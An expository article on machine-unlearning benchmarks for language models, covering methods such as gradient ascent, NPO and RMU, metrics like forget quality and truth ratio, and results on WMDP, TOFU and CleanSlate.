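# Benchmarks for Unlearning Harmful Content in AI Models

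## What unlearning is and what a test of it measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or uses chosen material. The material may be one person's data, a copyrighted book, or content that could help someone do serious harm, such as knowledge about biological weapons. An unlearning benchmark is a published set of test questions and scoring rules that researchers use to check how much of the material is gone and how much else the model lost. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

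### How a model stores what it learned

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure that combines them with a piece of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which can be part of a word). Training begins with random weights. Over an enormous amount of text, the training program repeatedly feeds in a passage, checks what probability the model gave to the word that came next, and shifts all the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The loss measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

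A model picks up facts during training because they help with prediction, and it stores them in its weights. Much of this storage seems to be in the MLP layers, blocks of the network whose weights connect one internal pattern directly to others. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a strongly active pattern, such as the one for a person's name, triggers the facts linked to it in these layers. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues constructed fact-storing layers from a formula and could then edit facts by swapping one layer for another.

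A model trained in the ordinary way has no separate part that can be swapped out to remove one training item. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report for the European Data Protection Board, compares trained models to lossy compression of their training data. Shrishak adds that one item is hard to trace because each training update builds on all the earlier ones, so an early document affects every later update, and because the order of the documents is random.

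The clean way to make a model unlearn unwanted material is to remove that material from the training data and train again from scratch. The forget set is the data or topic the model is meant to unlearn. The retain set is the data or topics where its performance should stay the same. A model trained without the forget set is called a retain-only model, and it shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

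For a large model, though, this means paying for the whole training run again, possibly after every request. Developers can save some of the cost by splitting the data into shards before training, so that a deletion only requires retraining on the shard that held the deleted item. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that they can't apply this scheme afterwards to a model trained without it.

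Retraining is also an inexact standard, because training is random and two runs on the same data give different weights. In theory, exact unlearning therefore means that the method yields the same distribution of possible models as retraining would, which no finite list of questions can establish. Comparing weights can't establish it either, because training sets with nothing in common can produce models with similar weights, as Shrishak notes. In practice, researchers can compare behaviour, but this requires a retain-only model, which is rarely available for a large commercial system. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, avoids this problem by training an existing model on facts about them in a short extra round (fine-tuning). Researchers can then produce a retain-only model by repeating only that round without the forget set.

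### From personal data to harmful content

The first motive for unlearning was privacy. On 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case that began when a Spanish man complained about what Google's search engine showed for his name (Margoni, 2014, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*). It became known as the "right to be forgotten" ruling, and it concerned search results rather than trained models.

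A year later Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, applied the idea to machine learning and gave the field its name. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to remove bad data, such as false examples an attacker might slip into a malware detector's training data, or activity that spoils a person's recommendations after a friend borrows their laptop. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that the model depends only on a few sums over the training data. A simple spam filter needs only counts of how often each word appears in spam, so it can forget an email by subtracting that email's words from the counts. On one malware detector, forgetting data this way took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Large neural networks have no such sums, so later researchers had to settle for approximations.

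Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Machine learning researchers often assume that this right also covers models trained on the data. Bogen and colleagues say this is still very much up for debate.

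Harmful content became a target of unlearning later than personal data did. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to try unlearning on language models, and they targeted harmful responses, copyrighted text and false statements. A request to delete personal data identifies particular records, whereas knowledge that helps with cyberattacks may be spread over millions of mostly harmless pages. The forget set therefore became a sample of texts representing a topic, and Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that these texts need not even have been in the training data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, still regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning, largely because personal data can be traced to particular records.

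### Unlearning, refusal training and data filtering

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with weapons has two other obvious options. One is to train the model to refuse, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between responses steer further training. This keeps the model's knowledge available for good uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws and may then fail to spot them in new code. The main doubt about refusal training is that the model also keeps the knowledge needed for harmful uses, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals.

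Another option is to filter the data before training, which amounts to building the retain-only model directly. Nothing can be extracted from dangerous documents if the model was never trained on them. But Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data doesn't guarantee what a model will output, because models generalise. A model can produce a particular phone number that was never in its training data, based on what it learned about phone numbers. It could also work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry. A narrow filter doesn't prevent this, and a broad one removes a lot of legitimate science. Developers also have to decide what to filter before they know what the finished model can do, and changing that decision requires another training run.

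Unlearning is attractive because it works on an existing model and takes about as much computing as some light extra training. It also needs only examples of what the developer doesn't want, which are cheaper to collect than well-written good answers. Yao and colleagues reported better alignment than RLHF with 2% of the computing time. That comparison favors unlearning more than it appears to, because their goal was only to stop harmful output, and they counted a string of nonsense as a success.

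The main doubt about unlearning is whether it removes anything. Barez and colleagues write that the methods typically mask capabilities, and that a little further training, even on harmless and unrelated data, can bring them back. Two words keep these outcomes apart. Suppression means that the model stops giving the material in ordinary use but can still be brought to give it. Removal means that the material can no longer be obtained from the model by the means tested. The last four words of that definition are important, because a new way of asking can always turn a case of removal into one of suppression. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more strictly, for taking data out of training altogether.)

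Unlearning shares an objection with refusal training, that the knowledge may still be in the model, and another with filtering, that the model may rebuild the knowledge from harmless parts. The case for unlearning rests mostly on cost and timing, and on the hope that it changes the model more deeply than refusal training does. Only tests can show whether it does. A developer can use all three methods.

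### Why every test needs at least two scores

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of ordinary training. Each step changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, making the unwanted text less probable. The update is θ ← θ + η∇L(forget), where θ is the weights, η is the step size and ∇L(forget) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

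Yao and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with harmful questions and answers as the forget set. After about 200 batches of examples, the model still gave harmful responses, even though the loss had risen above 60, high enough to suggest thorough forgetting. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with only blank space, but it could no longer answer ordinary questions either. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "Answer:" repeatedly.

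Every unlearning benchmark needs to score both forgetting and utility, which is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. A model that outputs only blanks would get full marks on a test of forgetting alone, because it never gives a harmful response, but it is useless. The original model has full utility and has forgotten nothing. An unlearning method is only interesting if it does better than a compromise between these two extremes.

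How a benchmark combines its forgetting and utility scores also matters. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. The blank model scores 1 for forgetting and 0 for utility, so its average is 0.5, close to the 0.6 of a method that scores 0.6 on both. Some comparisons therefore use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which gives the blank model 0 and the other method 0.6.

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) propose setting three limits before the test and requiring the model to meet all of them, instead of combining the scores. The limits are a maximum for what remains of the target, a minimum for retained performance, and a maximum for other changes outside the target. The model would have to meet them for every way of asking and at every point in time that the evaluators choose to test. Few experiments go that far, and a pass applies only to the conditions tested.

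### The main families of methods

Most methods since have tried to keep the forgetting of gradient ascent without the wreckage. Gradient difference adds a second term for the retain set. It minimises

−L(forget) + λ L(retain)

so the loss rises on the unwanted text while ordinary training continues on the rest. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Xu, Du and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, treat this as the representative form for most of the field. A weakness remains in the first term, which has no lower limit. The loss on the forget set can grow forever, and the method goes on pushing long after the text has become improbable.

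Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with that. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted response, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set, where β is a setting. This can't fall below zero, and the push weakens as r shrinks. With β at 1, an example whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value gets about 18% of its initial push. Researchers usually add a retain term here too. Xu and colleagues describe a test on TOFU in which giving that term more weight at first improved both utility and forgetting, and only later began to hurt forgetting, so the two aims don't conflict at every setting.

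SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model. In its simplest version, it replaces r in the NPO formula with the average probability per token of the response (a geometric mean), which corrects for the response's length. At the start of training, NPO gives every example equal weight, however likely the original model was to produce it, while SimNPO gives more weight to responses that the current model is more likely to produce.

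Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate a novice on the topic. It compares how probable each next word is after two prompts, one presenting the writer as an expert and the other as a novice, and trains the model towards the words the novice prompt favours. Further terms in the training loss protect other knowledge and keep the text fluent, which is meant to prevent the gibberish that gradient ascent produces.

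The simplest method is to train the model to refuse. Researchers pair each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know" and train on the pairs with the ordinary loss. This is refusal training on a smaller scale, and benchmarks often include it as a baseline. It can score well on forgetting in ordinary use, though the loss does not act directly on the knowledge itself. Utility falls if the refusals spread to harmless questions.

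Other methods rely less directly on a loss on the model's answers. RMU, which was introduced with the WMDP exam on hazardous knowledge, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. With task vectors, researchers train a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. With editing methods, they look for the neurons or layers that carry a fact and alter only those. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and rely on instructions in the prompt or a filter around the model, but Liu and colleagues doubt that these produce a genuinely unlearned model.

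### The common measures

Evaluators first have to check that the model knew the material before unlearning. A low score afterward is not evidence that unlearning worked if the score was just as low before, and Xu and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the test and what the model knows distorts the results.

The most common measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which takes little compute and has clear right answers. With four choices, guessing gives 25% on average, so the useful part of the scale runs from 25% to 100%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that scores 70% therefore knows 60% of the answers, and one that scores 40% knows 20%. Scores on small tests are noisy. On 100 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 17% and 33%.

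On a multiple-choice test, a score far below chance is a bad sign, because a model that avoids the right answer more often than a guesser would must still have some information about which answer is right. A score at chance shows only that the model doesn't pick the right letter more often than by guessing. It may still explain the subject in answer to an open question.

For written answers, many benchmarks use ROUGE, which measures how many words a response shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. If the reference is "The author was born in Karachi", the wrong answer "She was born in Lahore" shares three of the six words and scores 0.5, while the right answer "Karachi is her birthplace" scores 0.17. ROUGE is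 good at catching text that the model repeats word for word, but a lower score may only mean that the model now phrases things differently.

Utility scores often come from MMLU, a general exam of four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. A model that has collapsed will score badly on it, but the average can easily hide damage to one field. If accuracy in a single subject fell from 70% to chance and each subject counted equally, the overall score would drop by less than one point. MMLU answers are also single letters, so the score is little help in judging whether the model still writes well.

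When responses are free text and no reference answer exists, benchmarks use a judge model, a second language model that takes the question and the response and scores the response against written instructions. A judge can recognise a correct paraphrase that ROUGE would miss, and it can rate thousands of responses for harm in the time a person would need for a few dozen. It also makes mistakes, and its scores can change with the wording of its instructions. If the instructions cover only harm, the judge will pass a blank response.

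## How harmful material is defined for unlearning experiments

In unlearning experiments, the "harmful material" a model should forget is usually one of three things: hazardous knowledge, harmful behaviour that the model will produce on request, or the harmful use of a dual-use concept such as cybersecurity, which also has many good uses. A model can pass a test of one and fail a test of another. For example, a model that has lost its expert knowledge of viruses may still write a convincing scam email.

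*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. The benchmark tests entity-level unlearning, in which a model should forget everything about certain people. Instance-level unlearning would remove only the answer to one specific question about a person, and Maini and colleagues left it for later because it wasn't yet clear how to do entity-level unlearning. Behaviour-level unlearning means making a model forget bad behaviours. They accepted that alignment to human values can be framed this way, but they left it to the large research field already working on alignment and focused on the right to be forgotten. Hazardous knowledge is a whole subject, so none of these levels quite fits it, though entity-level unlearning comes closest.

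### Hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) targets knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The aim is for a model to keep basic science but lose the specialist knowledge that borders on the most dangerous details. Proxy questions test whether the model still has that specialist knowledge. The forget set is a sample of specialist texts that excludes these questions, because the model is supposed to lose the subject and not just the answers. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on the questions falls to about chance level while scores on general tests stay roughly the same.

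An exam of this kind can't detect harm that needs no specialist knowledge, such as threats or abuse. It also doesn't show which good uses were lost along with the knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote a chemistry exam but left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure that the safety benefit of unlearning the subject would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

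### Harmful behaviour

Here the forget set contains requests and responses instead of articles. Yao and colleagues, for example, took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Unlearning succeeds if the model stops giving harmful responses, and a judge model or a smaller classifier usually decides which responses are harmful.

An unlearning experiment can closely resemble ordinary safety training. In one experiment, *DualOptim+* (2026) tunes a model on 20,000 everyday instructions as the retain set and 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set. A classifier measures how often the responses are safe, and a separate set of prompts tests for over-refusal.

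This definition covers harms that no exam could test for, such as insults. But it also counts a refusal as a success, so testing a model in ordinary use can't show whether the harmful material was removed or only suppressed.

### Harmful use of a dual-use concept

Kale and Harris (2026) argue in *ConceptGuard* that a safe model should stop applying a concept harmfully but keep applying it well, without losing isolated facts or the whole concept. Their forget set contains harmful responses, each paired with a benign use of the same concept. Unlearning succeeds if the model does little harm on the harmful requests and still answers the benign ones helpfully, so a model that stops answering all cybersecurity questions would fail.

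But a model that passes still understands the concept, by design, so someone who disguises a harmful request as an innocent one might get an answer. Kale and Harris also leave out concepts they consider inherently malicious, so their benchmark covers harms such as fraud and disinformation but not catastrophic ones. A good score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe in the areas WMDP covers.

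### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language compared

The difference between knowledge and behaviour may also affect which unlearning method works. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026), Atil, Gupta and Passonneau tried to unlearn dangerous knowledge and toxic language in the same four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. For dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity texts as the forget set and tested the models on its exam. For toxic language, they used a collection of toxic sentences as the forget set, then had a classifier score the models' responses to prompts that tend to draw out abuse. They used MMLU to measure utility in both cases.

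Their method for dangerous knowledge is a variant of RMU. Let h be the model's internal activity as it reads part of a forget text, and u a random direction chosen in advance. The method minimises

1 − cos(h, u)

which is smallest when h points along u, so that dangerous text sets off activity unrelated to its meaning. A second term keeps activity on ordinary text pointing the way it did before, and the training procedure adjusts the balance between the two as it goes.

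Using the same objective on toxic text reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. An objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%, depending on the model. To build it, Atil and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic text from the model's activity, h, at different layers. Each probe gives a direction, d, that signals toxicity at its layer. In Llama 3.1, the directions at different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so changing one direction at one layer leaves much of the signal elsewhere. Atil and colleagues contrast this with factual knowledge, which earlier studies traced to more stable places in a model. The new objective minimises the sum of (h · d)² over nine layers, which removes the activity along each layer's toxicity direction.

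A combined score from 0 to 1 multiplies forgetting by MMLU accuracy, after correcting for chance. Models score around 0.3 on dangerous knowledge even before unlearning, because they don't know every answer on the exam. The RMU variant raised this score by 0.03 to 0.15 on three of the models. On Llama 3.1 it scored 0.00, meaning the model's general knowledge had fallen to about chance. On toxicity, ordinary RMU didn't improve the score of any model, while the new objective added 0.09 on Llama 3.1 and 0.02 or 0.03 on the others.

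These results show that a method built for knowledge can fail on behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the two need different methods in principle. The toxicity objective used probes trained on human-labelled examples, whereas RMU pushes towards a random direction, and some of the gap may come from that extra information. Atil and colleagues also do not report testing the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge.

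### Where forget sets come from

Even when harmful material is clearly defined, someone has to find the texts that fit the definition. Maini and colleagues describe finding these texts and unlearning them as the two major challenges in real unlearning. TOFU addresses only the second, because it supplies the forget set.

For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used research papers that were sources for the exam questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword search. They then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail on attacks, and kept those that scored at least 9. Researchers often call both sets expert-curated, although a model did the last round of selection for the cybersecurity set.

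Safety datasets take less work to use as a source because they already contain harmful requests with responses, which suits a definition based on behaviour. The harmful responses in ConceptGuard came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an existing dataset, and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones. Kale and Harris warn that an unlearning method could separate harmful from benign responses by their style instead of by harm. Responses from an old model are also limited to what that model knew, so they may poorly represent what a stronger model could offer.

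A language model can also write the whole forget set. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a kind of textbook given only the name of a field. The model divided the field into 10 subfields, listed 800 points for four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD, and wrote five short chapters on each point. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

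Zhu and colleagues compared these textbooks with WMDP's own forget sets and with some cheaper alternatives. They used two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and three methods: RMU, ELM and representation rerouting, a relative of RMU. They scored each result as

U = −½ S_f + ½ S_r

where S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the WMDP exam and S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests. Reaching chance level on the exam with no other damage would give about 32 in biosecurity and about 22 in cybersecurity. The table shows the average of their scores over the six combinations of model and method.

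| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's own set | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Model-written textbooks | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Passages that a model picked from large web datasets | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Model-written lists of key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Scraped texts filtered by length or keyword | not tested | 4.3 |

In biosecurity, WMDP's set did better than the textbooks in five of the six combinations. It may have had an advantage because it contains papers that the exam questions were based on. In cybersecurity, the textbooks did better on average, but only because of one combination in which WMDP's set badly damaged the model, cutting its accuracy on school mathematics from 50% to 4%. Without that combination, WMDP's set averages 17.6 and the textbooks 16.8. The textbooks are therefore a reasonable substitute, though probably a worse one in biosecurity.

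Results could differ greatly between forget sets. Zhu and colleagues used RMU on Llama 3, which initially scored 71% on the biosecurity exam. Its accuracy fell to 28% with WMDP's set and to 49% with the textbooks, but stayed at 71% with the lists of key facts. Someone who had tried only those lists might have concluded that RMU doesn't work.

Variety seems to be part of the explanation. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write chapters without the intermediate steps, the text became more repetitive and the average biosecurity score fell from 17.8 to 14.2, though the cybersecurity score hardly changed. Original texts aren't always best either. For unlearning the Harry Potter novels, model-written textbooks averaged 28.1, while excerpts from the novels averaged 15.9.

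### CleanSlate and the choice of what to forget

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces the CleanSlate benchmark to test the choice of forget set directly. It covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books, so its results apply to harmful material only by analogy. The task is to stop a model from reproducing a chosen set of works, usually 50, word for word without affecting other works or the model's knowledge about any work. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact 100 characters that follow.

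Deleting the official lyrics of a song from the training data would not be enough, because the words also appear in many other documents. Jha and colleagues found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a code file, a news story about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. New songs can also contain old text, such as a song by The Weeknd that quotes a poem from 1910.

The first forget sets were built by searching training data for text that matched the requested works. Unlearning them with SimNPO on six models removed 21–22% of the extractable passages from the requested works on average, depending on the search method, and 23–26% from works that nobody had asked the model to forget. A second experiment deliberately made the test unfair by using the test passages themselves as the forget set. This removed 99% of the requested passages, but also 86% of the others, and scores on general tests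 fell by an average of 5.5 points.

The forget set clearly affects the result here, but so does the unlearning method. On three of the models, Jha and colleagues tested different unlearning methods with identical forget sets from one search method. SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested passages, RMU removed 32.8%, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the unwanted words made less likely, removed 98.2%. UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages that should have stayed. No combination they tried selectively removed the requested passages. The forget sets found by search also differed in size as well as content, and larger sets meant more training steps.

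Finding all the texts that support knowledge of a hazardous subject is probably even harder than finding those that support song lyrics, because the knowledge can appear in any wording, whereas lyrics have an exact wording to search for. CleanSlate doesn't test this.

### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge added for the test

*PreUnlearn* (2026) divides unlearning experiments into two designs. In TOFU and in MUSE, a benchmark based on books and news, researchers first fine-tune a model on new material and then make it unlearn part of that material. In WMDP, the model already has the knowledge from pretraining, its original training. ConceptGuard covers harmful content but follows TOFU's design. Its models could reproduce very little of the harmful text until Kale and Harris fine-tuned them on it.

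Adding the material first lets researchers train a retain-only model with little compute. They also know exactly where the knowledge came from and that the forget set matches what the model learned. Nobody has a full list of what a model learned in pretraining, so a forget set for that knowledge can easily include material the model never learned and omit material it did.

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such errors in a privacy setting. They taught a model some facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, held back others, and then used gradient ascent to remove only part of what it had learned. The probability it gave to the right answers fell from nearly 1 to 0.31 on the facts in the forget set. On other facts about the same authors it fell to 0.62, hardly lower than the 0.66 for facts about unrelated authors. Forgetting therefore didn't spread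 from the listed facts to the rest of what the model knew about a person. Adding never-learned facts to the forget set barely improved forgetting, but lowered the probability for unrelated authors to 0.41. Gradient ascent doesn't protect the retain set, so better methods may do less damage. *PULSE* (2025), which tests models that handle images, avoids never-learned facts by using only celebrities whom the model can already identify well.

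The main disadvantage of added knowledge is that it may be too easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares added knowledge with pretraining knowledge in two models that handle images and text. It pairs real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and uses NPO with the same settings throughout. Performance on the added knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on pretraining knowledge fell much more slowly. This is likely because recently added facts have few connections to other knowledge, so unlearning mostly has to reverse the latest round of training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that fine-tuning on a small set of invented facts can also damage the model before unlearning starts.

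The right test design depends on how the model learned the harmful material. A test that first adds harmful material to the model is realistic when a developer wants to undo a customer's fine-tuning on harmful examples. But most knowledge about biological or cyber weapons comes from pretraining, and a method that quickly removes added harmful text may do much worse at removing that knowledge.

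## TOFU: comparison with a model that never learned the material

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests whether a model can forget facts that it learned through fine-tuning. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used unlearning benchmarks. TOFU contains nothing harmful, but it comes with a retain-only model, which was fine-tuned without the facts to be forgotten. Researchers can therefore compare an unlearned model with the result that unlearning is meant to produce.

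### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial run with few instructions, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Another model trained on similar text might guess such details without seeing these questions and answers. For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

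Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs. This raised Llama 2 7B's ROUGE score on a sample of them from 0.36 to 0.98. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions), which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. A method's compute may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, because processing all the training data for every deletion would be little better than retraining.

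Because these authors don't appear in any model's pretraining data, researchers can make a retain-only model just by fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining pairs. They can also download one. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), for example, uses retain-only models from OpenUnlearning, a shared code library.

A model can often answer questions about material it never saw, so the target score on the forget set is the reference model's score, not zero. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, the model retrained without the forget set still correctly answered 77–85% of the forget questions, because some answers followed from the retained data. Pushing accuracy below that level moves a model away from the target.

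TOFU also measures damage at three distances from the forget set: the other invented authors (the retain set), real authors, and world facts. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the data from Llama 2, ROUGE fell sharply on the retain set, fell less on real authors, and hardly changed on world facts.

### The truth ratio

For each forget question, TOFU compares how probable the model finds a right answer and several wrong ones. Let s(a) be the average probability per token that the model gives to an answer a (the same geometric mean that SimNPO uses). The truth ratio is

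R = [s(w₁) + s(w₂) + s(w₃) + s(w₄) + s(w₅)] / [5 s(c)]

where c is a paraphrase of the correct answer and w₁ to w₅ are wrong answers in the same style. GPT-4 wrote all six. For a question about the genre of an invented novelist, Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase says historical fiction and a wrong answer says romance. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the paraphrase gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, and the model clearly favours the truth. A model that has no idea should have a ratio closer to 1.

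Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase of the training answer because fine-tuning makes the answer's exact wording unusually probable, even if the model would not state the same fact in other words.

In *Nullify* (2026), the truth ratios of the original model peak at 0.56–0.58, while those of the retain-only models centre on about 0.9. Unlearning should raise the ratios to the retain-only level but not above it.

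### Forget quality

Forget quality is the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retain-only models on the forget set. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of forget questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retain-only model. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

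D = max |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A score near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference, and a score below 0.05 counts as a failure. With n questions, the formula in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) reduces to approximately

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

when p is small or moderate. Suppose the largest gap is 0.2. With 40 forget questions, p is about 0.40 and the model passes comfortably. With 400 questions, p is about 0.0000002 and the model fails, although the gap is exactly the same. The largest gap that passes is about 0.30 on the 1% split, 0.14 on the 5% split and 0.10 on the 10% split. A forget quality of 0.6 on one split therefore can't be compared with 0.6 on another. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) puts it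 well: the score "measures detectability rather than magnitude".

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends the 0.05 threshold as a widely accepted convention that suits a dataset of 4,000 items. But the test uses only the 40 to 400 forget questions, so the size of the whole dataset doesn't justify the threshold.

Maini and colleagues checked the score on models for which they knew what to expect. Retain-only models from different splits scored 0.77 to 0.99 against each other on forget data, as expected. A pretrained Llama 2 that was never trained on any of the invented authors scored 0.165 on the 1% split, 0.030 on the 5% split and 0.003 on the 10% split. Maini and colleagues treat these scores as a match, but two of the three are below their own threshold, so a model can fail even if it never learned about the forgotten authors. The likely reason for the low scores is that the retain-only model was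 trained on at least 180 other invented biographies and learned the usual style of TOFU's answers.

### Utility

TOFU's utility score combines nine numbers. On each of the three other question sets, it uses the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE-L recall of the model's written answer, and max(0, 1 − R), which is higher when the model prefers the truth. Utility is their harmonic mean:

U = 9 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₉)

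If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the sum in the denominator is 8.9 + 20 = 28.9, so utility is 9 / 28.9, or about 0.31. The ordinary average would be 0.81, too high to reveal the failure.

Even an undamaged model has a utility well below 1. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) measured 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B before any unlearning, because its probabilities and truth ratios on real authors and world facts are only moderate. In their tests on the 10% split, UNDIAL raised utility to 0.70 even though the model's written answers became slightly worse. They prefer a harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores alone. This is a sensible check on what the model writes, but it also favours their own method, which lowers the probability of right answers on the retain set from 0.99 to about 0.42 while leaving the written answers almost unchanged.

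### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Maini and colleagues tested four methods on Llama 2 7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model: gradient ascent, gradient difference, a variant that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones, and training on replies such as "I don't know". On the 1% split, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, and doubling the number of training passes on Phi-1.5 didn't help. On the larger splits, some models reached high forget quality, but only after a severe loss of utility. One of these models answered a question about an author's future plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running".

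Scores have since risen a lot with new methods such as T3-Unlearning and EASE. Block and colleagues' T3-Unlearning first flattens the original model's probabilities for the next word, then multiplies each by a small classifier's estimate of how likely the word is to belong with the retain set. EASE, which Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced in November in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, trains two small assistant models, one on the forget set together with the most similar retained examples and the other on only those retained examples. It then subtracts the first assistant's scores for each possible next word from the original model's scores and adds the second's, applying a weight to each assistant's scores.

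Both studies used versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell in the table gives forget quality, then utility.

| Method | 5% split, Block and colleagues | 5% split, Cong and colleagues | 10% split, Block and colleagues | 10% split, Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.02 / 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.20 |
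| Gradient difference | 0.00 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| NPO | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.54 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.26 / 0.59 |
| The study's own method | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.66 |

Several methods now pass on the larger splits and keep most of the model's utility, which none did in 2024. *Nullify* reports 0.96 on the 5% split and 0.58 on the 10% split. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports better forget quality than SimNPO on the 10% split, using a single, carefully calculated change to the weights. On the 1% split, EASE scores 0.98 on this model and 0.99 on Llama 2 7B.

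The older methods' scores are much less stable across papers. On the 10% split, SimNPO easily beats NPO in Block and colleagues' tests but loses badly in Cong and colleagues'. On the 1% split, gradient ascent never got above 0.01 on Llama 2 in 2024, but Cong and colleagues report 0.40 on the same model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* agrees with the older result. On two smaller models, no existing method passed the 1% split without collapsing, while the paper's own method scored 0.77 and 0.92.

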